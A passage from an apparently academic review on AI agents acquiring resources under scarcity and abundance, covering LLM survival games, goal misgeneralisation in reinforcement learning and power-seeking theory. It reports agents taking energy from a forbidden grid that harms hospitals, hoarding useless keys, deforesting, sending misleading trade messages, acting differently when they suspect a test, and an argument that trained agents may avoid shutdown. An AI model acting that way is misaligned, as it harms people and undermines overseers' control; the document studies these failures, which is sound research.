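*TerraLingua* (2026) included a plentiful world. Its agents, which ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, were more aggressive there than in most of the scarce worlds. But they could also remember the previous 20 steps instead of one, which could have affected their behaviour. The fairest comparison is with a scarce world whose agents had the same long memory. Populations in that world lasted 755 steps on average, compared with 419 in the plentiful one. Five runs of each are too few to show that plenty is harmful, but the results don't support the idea that plenty is enough to make a population stable.

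### Taking more than survival requires

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested whether models would harm people to get energy. Four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns, and each copy needs 12.5 units of energy to do so. They can draw up to five units at a time from a shared battery or give energy to one another. They can also take ten units at a time from a forbidden power grid. According to the prompt, this will harm people by cutting power to hospitals and homes.

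Each agent starts with 30, 15 or 10 units, and the battery holds the same amount. At the two higher levels, agents can survive without taking anything. At the lowest, everyone can survive if each agent draws exactly 2.5 units from the battery. An agent needs the forbidden grid only if others take more than their share.

The table shows the average number of times that each group used the forbidden grid, for six of the 11 models.

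| Model | 30 units each | 15 units each | 10 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Mohammadi and Yavari found that the first five of these 11 models changed their behaviour significantly with the level of resources, while the other six, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not. At the lowest resource level, only 45% of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents and 40% of Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B agents survived, although fair sharing would have saved them all. Agents of every model rarely or never gave energy to one another.

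The need to survive explains little of the harmful behaviour. Most of Gemini 2.0 Flash's increase came between the two higher levels, where its agents already had enough to survive. At the lowest level, its groups took about 360 units from the grid, although the four agents together needed only 50.

An agent that cared only about survival might keep adding to its reserves in case something went wrong, as Bostrom argued about completable goals. But some agents seem to have misjudged their needs. In one run, a Gemini agent with 16 units and at most nine turns left described its power as "dangerously low" and used the grid.

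The prompt's wording may have contributed. It gave agents the primary goal of surviving "by maintaining your personal power", which a model could take as a reason to keep its power high throughout. Agents also received a warning whenever they fell below five units, even if they had enough left to last until the end.

### Reasoning, imitation, wording or a recognised test

If models take resources because they have worked out that the resources are useful, their behaviour should depend on how useful the resources are. Rehm found some sensitivity to scarcity when models sharing a simulated lake voted on a law that would permanently remove one agent. Removing an agent helps the group only in a shortage, and models accepted their own removal in 4% of votes when fish were plentiful, 8% when supply barely met demand and 34% when the lake could not feed everyone. But these votes were about sacrifice,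 so they do not show that the same models would reason well about acquiring resources for themselves.

Researchers could test agents' reasoning more directly by changing how much they need without changing how much they have. In Mohammadi and Yavari's game, 15 units are enough for 13 turns but not for 20. If models use the forbidden grid equally often in both cases, they are probably reacting to the number 15 or to the survival theme rather than calculating what they need. In the Sugarscape-style world, researchers could compare attacks that transfer the victim's energy with attacks that destroy it, because an agent that attacks only to get energy should stop when attacking yields none.

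Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models learn survival strategies from human writing, which is full of people struggling to stay alive. One of their experiments fits this view. They told agents to collect treasure and put deadly poison in the way. GPT-4o complied in only a third of these trials, though it always complied when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro complied in every trial, even with the poison. An agent that valued survival only as a means of getting the treasure would gain nothing by staying alive without it. GPT-4o may have copied a human attitude to death, or its training may have made it cautious about instructions that looked harmful.

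Researchers could test for imitation by keeping the numbers the same and changing the story. Piatti and colleagues came close to this with three scenarios about fish, grazing land and river pollution, all with the same mathematics. Models did best in the fish scenario, possibly because it had fewer quantities to track. A better comparison would use equally simple stories, some about starvation and others about something unfamiliar that nobody associates with survival.

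Rehm's results suggest that prompts can have very large effects when resources are scarce, but much smaller ones when they are plentiful. When the lake could not feed everyone, models accepted their own removal in 91% of votes after a note about their duty to the community, and in 2.5% after a note telling them to act in their own interest. When fish were plentiful, the same notes made a difference of less than ten percentage points. An experiment that uses only one prompt could therefore greatly overstate or understate the effect of scarcity. Researchers need to test several prompts at every level of supply.

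Models might also behave differently because they recognise a test. The closest evidence comes from the "game" sentence in Masumori and Ikegami's study. GPT-4o attacked less when the prompt included it, but Gemini-2.5-Pro did not. With six trials per prompt, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would occur about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect. The result is also hard to interpret, since a model told it is in a game could become more careful because it suspects a test, or more willing to kill because nobody will really die.

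Experiments would be more informative if they used a more realistic resource. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use up a limited budget with every token (a short piece of text) they generate, and stop operating when it runs out. Researchers could present this budget as either part of a game or an ordinary workplace limit, vary its size, and ask the models afterwards whether they had thought the situation was real. If scarcity affected only the models that thought they were playing a game, the results would be weak evidence of how models behave at work.

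## Agents trained under one level of scarcity and used under another

Developers also decide, often without meaning to, how scarce resources are while an AI system learns. A delivery robot might train with a battery that barely lasts the day and then go to work next to a charging station. If it keeps hoarding charge there, the instrumental argument doesn't explain why, because the extra charge no longer helps it make deliveries. Training may have taught it to pursue charge for its own sake.

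### What training leaves undecided

In a game where opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward of 1, an agent that collects k keys in a level with c chests can open at most min(k, c) chests. With three keys and six chests, each key lets the agent open one more chest. An agent that wants keys, and opens the chests it passes, therefore earns almost the same reward as an agent that wants to open chests.

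The rules "pick up every key" and "pick up a key if there is a chest left to use it on" lead to different choices only when there are more keys than chests. If that never happens in training, both rules earn the same reward, so something other than the reward must determine which one the agent learns.

This makes goal misgeneralisation possible. The trained agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the simplest, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only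 by reaching the coin.

Langosco and colleagues suggest two necessary conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new settings, and there must be a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not afterwards. An agent is more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler than the intended goal or that gives more frequent feedback. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about things like food and love.

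A scarce resource is a natural proxy for success because the agent has to gather it before it can achieve anything. "More is better" is also a simpler rule than "more is better until there is enough".

### Keys the agent could not use

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play Keys and Chests, a game set in randomly generated mazes. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it headed for the keys it was already carrying, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the game trying to reach them.

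The table shows what each key is worth if training levels have three keys and six chests, while test levels have six keys and three chests.

| Key | Chests it adds in training | Chests it adds in the test | Value to an agent that wants keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to third | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Fourth to sixth | None exist | 0 each | 1 each |

Under the intended goal, the agent needs only three keys. Keys four to six are worth nothing, and fetching them takes time. Suppose each takes 20 steps and the agent fetches all three before opening the last chest. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, the 60-step delay reduces the value of that chest by about 6% and the total value of all three chests by about 2%. The loss is much larger if time runs out before the agent reaches the last chest.

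Because the penalty is so small, the habit might survive even if the agent met a few levels with plentiful keys in training. Langosco and colleagues did find much lower average rewards in the test mazes than in training, but they describe the excess collecting without counting the surplus keys or unopened chests.

They summarize the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Other descriptions might fit its behaviour equally well, and the agent may not have had anything like an explicit goal. But any description has to explain why it pursued keys that could not earn it a reward, since an agent that valued keys only for opening chests would have ignored those keys.

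A resource can also become useless because the need for it disappears. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an example in Monster Gridworld, where an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. Shields are useless once no monsters are left.

One group of agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test games, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games picked up shields only about as often as an agent that moved at random once the monsters were gone.

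In the short training games, the agents earned rewards for apples and never for shields, which gave some evidence about what mattered. But collecting shields worked well enough in those games that training did not remove the strategy. The agents ended up somewhere between the intended behaviour and treating shields as all that mattered.

### A forest felled by a better woodcutter

In Keys and Chests, researchers changed the supply. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, Tree Gridworld, the agent changed it. The agent lives in a small world with at most ten trees and earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down. If n trees are left, the chance that a new one appears at the next step is

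max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n)/log(11)).

| Trees left | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 29% | 3.5 steps |
| 6 | 24% | 4.1 steps |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 8.7% | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 steps |

Going from nine trees to one makes the wait for a new tree about three times as long, while felling the last tree makes it almost 90,000 times as long. As in the renewable-stock model, a patient agent should leave some of the resource alone, and here it is most important to spare the last tree.

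The agent learned in a single run, with no resets and no separate test. For efficiency, Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of the world at once, all with the same learning agent. At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so most worlds had all ten trees. Any improvement in its chopping raised its reward. At this stage, an agent trying to chop as fast as possible and one trying to chop sustainably would both have needed to get better at chopping.

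As the agent became more skilled at chopping trees, the forest shrank. The agent kept seeking out trees even when only one to three were left. It deforested most of the worlds and then earned almost nothing for a long period. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when there were only a few, and both the forest and the agent's reward recovered. By the end, it mostly ignored trees when there were six or fewer, chopped readily when there were seven or more, and usually kept between six and nine standing.

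The recovery depended on the tiny chance of regrowth on bare ground. If all 256 worlds were bare, a tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps, which would occasionally let the agent learn what happens when it spares one. When Shah and colleagues set the chance of regrowth to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and the forest never came back.

This agent stayed in the same environment, but as its skill grew, it became able to do lasting damage there. The twelve agents in the apple game went through a similar phase, stripping the map once they became good at finding apples, but that game restored the apples every 1,000 steps.

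It is less clear that the woodcutter had the wrong goal. An agent that wanted a lasting supply of wood, but had never seen a forest run out, might have made the same mistake. Shah and colleagues count the case as goal misgeneralisation because their definition concerns behaviour, and requires only that the agent has the skills for the intended task but acts in a way that fits another goal better. Impatience does not explain the mistake well, since the same agent later learned to hold back.

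### Opposite changes, the same excess

Both agents took too much when the supply changed. Keys went from scarce to abundant, but the key collector had never had more keys than it needed, so it hadn't learned that a key could be worthless. The woodcutter hadn't learned that a standing tree could be worth more than a felled one, because trees had been plentiful and it had never caused a shortage before they were nearly exhausted.

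The damage differed greatly between the two cases. An agent that collects surplus keys makes needless detours, which end when the keys run out, but an agent that fells the last tree can lose every later reward. A habit formed under scarcity may therefore be mostly wasteful when supplies improve, whereas a habit formed in plenty can destroy a resource that can grow back only if some of it is left.

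A change in scarcity can also lead an agent to acquire too little. A robot that learned beside a charger might never learn to look for one, and could run out of power once chargers were far apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible example of such a failure. Agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did worse than other agents on levels with few keys and many chests. The result does not show whether they collected too few keys or failed in some other way.

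Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. They call for experiments that vary many features that stayed fixed in training and measure how often this causes goal misgeneralisation. One fixed feature they list for real systems is that clean water is cheap and relatively plentiful in developed countries.

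### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to predict what an agent will do in a situation that training did not cover. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's choices in training were optimal. A reward function in this set stays in it if we change its reward for a state the agent never visited in training.

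They then imagine that the agent reaches a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose one of the compatible goals gives a reward of 5 for shutdown and 2 for each visit to another state, which the agent could visit repeatedly. In their model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. If the discounted number of visits to the other state is 2, shutting down is worth 5 and carrying on is worth 4, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards produces a goal that fits the training record equally well, but shutdown is now worth 2 and carrying on is worth 10, so the agent avoids shutdown.

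If this swap works with n states, each compatible goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n others that do not, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. The share is at least half with one such state and at least 90% with nine.

Patience increases n, because the swap works only if the discounted number of visits exceeds 1. An agent with γ = 0.9 satisfies this for any state it can reach within 22 steps and then stay in. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 459 steps.

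The argument also assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, that rewards are never negative, and that no state from training is reachable from the new situation. Krakovna and Kramar list all of these as simplifications that future work should relax.

Changes in scarcity do not always satisfy the last assumption. It holds in the example with six keys and three chests. Every state the agent can reach there has either fewer than three chests left, or three chests and all six keys unspent, and neither occurs in a training level with three keys and six chests. But an agent with one tree left can wait for the forest to regrow, which returns it to conditions familiar from training. Its training then restricts how much it can value the future, and the proof no longer applies. The assumption will often fail in this way when the scarce resource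 regenerates, because the shortage can end.

An agent also won't necessarily take surplus resources just because a goal of doing so is compatible with its training. Goals that value a fourth key at 1, 0 or −1 all fit training levels that contain only three keys. If training chose among these goals at random, the agent would be as likely to avoid a fourth key as to seek it. Langosco and colleagues' agent sought extra keys, probably because "keys are good" is an easy rule to learn. Whether an agent takes surplus resources therefore depends more on which goals training tends to produce than on how many goals fit the training levels.

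That also weakens the argument about shutdown, which is already open to Thorstad's objection to counting states that an agent may value equally. Tarsney points out more generally that results resting on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to instrumental convergence, because it is meant to cover a wide range of both.

There is some direct evidence that agents behave consistently in situations their training did not cover. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and in many cases then trained them to reach a different one. They then gave 108 agents choices between pairs of objects, using 276 pairs. Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. In about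 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often.

Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when they were irrelevant to the new goal. When the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, agents also learned a much weaker preference for the new goal's other feature. If preferences for resources persist as those for shapes and colours did, an agent that first learns to gather a scarce resource may keep some of that preference after further training where the resource is plentiful. This is a conjecture, because Brown and Young did not vary scarcity and their agents were small.

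### Choosing levels that reveal the mistake

One remedy is to train agents under both plenty and scarcity. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced their agent's tendency to ignore it. But developers may not know which levels matter, and an agent that misbehaves only in rare levels loses very little reward on average.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose training agents to minimize regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result in a level:

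regret = best achievable value − value the agent achieves.

Suppose an agent that hoards keys has no regret in key-poor levels and a regret of 0.4 in key-rich ones. If one training level in 1,000 is key-rich, hoarding lowers the agent's average result by only 0.0004, which ordinary training could easily fail to correct. An adversary that picks levels to maximize regret will instead choose key-rich ones until the agent stops hoarding. This training aims to minimize the agent's largest regret, a goal called minimax regret.

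They prove that when revealing levels are rare enough, an agent can come within a small margin of the best average result in training and still pursue the wrong goal afterwards. An agent within the same margin of minimax regret is also within that margin of the best result on any mixture of the levels the adversary could have chosen. The guarantee does not cover other levels.

The experiments used three maze games. In two of them a mouse looks for cheese, which in most training levels lies in a corner or on a dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests in which ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, and revealing levels have ten keys and three chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of revealing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also did runs with no revealing levels and runs with only revealing levels.

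The researchers compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with two approximations to minimax regret. One stores levels with high estimated regret and returns to them. The other, called ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. Both approximations need an estimate of the best achievable result in a level, for which the researchers used the highest reward the agent had ever earned there. For comparison, they also calculated the best result exactly, which in Keys and Chests meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level.

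Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralisation in Keys and Chests and in the corner game until about 10% of levels were revealing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent it. The regret-based methods usually needed fewer revealing levels, and ACCEL with exact calculations was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

With the practical estimate, however, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. An agent rarely opens all three chests by chance in a level with so few. If it has never done well there, the estimate treats a poor result as the best available, which leaves little estimated regret for the adversary to exploit. The method was therefore least reliable in the game that most directly concerns a change from scarcity to abundance.

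Abdel Sadek and colleagues also improve on the earlier evidence by measuring how many keys the agents carried. When keys are plentiful, a level has at most three chests, so an agent that carries more than three keys is collecting too many. Agents whose training led to low rewards in these levels also tended to carry more keys, which supports the view that they were pursuing keys and not getting lost.

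The approach depends on developers being able to create the revealing levels and reward the right behaviour in them. The adversary cannot find such levels if they never appear and it cannot create them by editing. When edits could change the numbers of keys and chests or move the cheese, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even without any revealing levels at the start, but someone still had to decide that those features were worth changing.

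### Would a language model make the same mistake?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad accepts that a simple agent may hoard keys, but argues that goals misgeneralize less as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He thinks a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is less likely to collect keys and ignore chests. Any current language model, he notes, can explain why this would be a mistake, and GPT-4o called hoarding keys "counterproductive" when he suggested it.

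The experiments give some support to his point about breadth. More varied training prevented the mistake with coins and shields, and enough of it prevented the mistake with keys. A language model has learned about both scarcity and abundance from human writing, but this helps only if training also teaches it to act on what it has learned.

GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence of that. Thorstad's question described the mistake, so the model only had to recognize it, whereas an agent at work has to notice for itself that it has enough. The mistake in his question was also cruder than the one Langosco and colleagues' agent made. That agent did open chests, but it first collected keys it didn't need. And an agent that had come to value keys for their own sake could still explain perfectly what the game rewards.

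One of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows a language model failing in this way. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from 2021, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two numbers missing. In each example, the computer asked the user for both numbers before giving the answer, so information from the user was always scarce. Gopher did well on new problems with one or three missing numbers, but when nothing was missing it tended to ask anyway, for example asking for the value of 6 when given 6 + 2.

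The prompt said that the computer gives the answer when it knows all the values, so Gopher had a correct description of the task and still followed the pattern in the examples. The parallel is only partial, because Gopher picked up the habit from a prompt rather than from rewards, and current models are far more capable. But this case shows that broad training on text does not always prevent the mistake.

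Studies of larger models from 2026 have looked at scarcity during use, but not at a change in scarcity between training and use. *The Energy Society* cut the number of jobs available to language-model agents from 12 to 6 per round. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but the three small models lasted the whole game. Two of the small models became more efficient in the cooperative version, possibly because a shorter list made good jobs easier to spot.

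*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined messages between agents that traded with one another. The odds that a message was misaligned were 1.58 times as high when the sender's stock was low. For example, if 5% of messages from well-stocked agents were misaligned, about 7.7% of messages from low-stock agents would be. The link was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when other AI models judged the messages. The researchers also could not tell whether agents misstated things to get resources or checked their facts less carefully under pressure. Neither study shows how a model trained under scarcity would behave when resources are plentiful.

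That question matters because most current systems, after broad training on text, are trained with rewards on narrower tasks, where time, computing power or the number of allowed searches may always be tight. Brown and Young's results suggest that early lessons can survive later training. A system might therefore keep a sensible understanding it learned from text, or a tendency to seek resources it learned in an early round of rewards.

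A direct test would train some copies of a language model on research tasks in which searches always run short, and other copies on the same tasks with searches to spare. Researchers would then give both groups plenty of searches, count how many each copy made after finding the answer, and ask it whether those searches were useful. If the copies trained in scarcity made more of these searches than the others but answered that they weren't useful, being able to explain the mistake would not have prevented it.

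Thorstad's argument about scale is stronger. He argues that no known example of goal misgeneralisation is nearly severe enough to lead an agent to disempower humanity, and nothing in these experiments contradicts him. But the key collector stopped because the maze ran out of keys, and the experiment did not test how far it would have gone with an unlimited supply.
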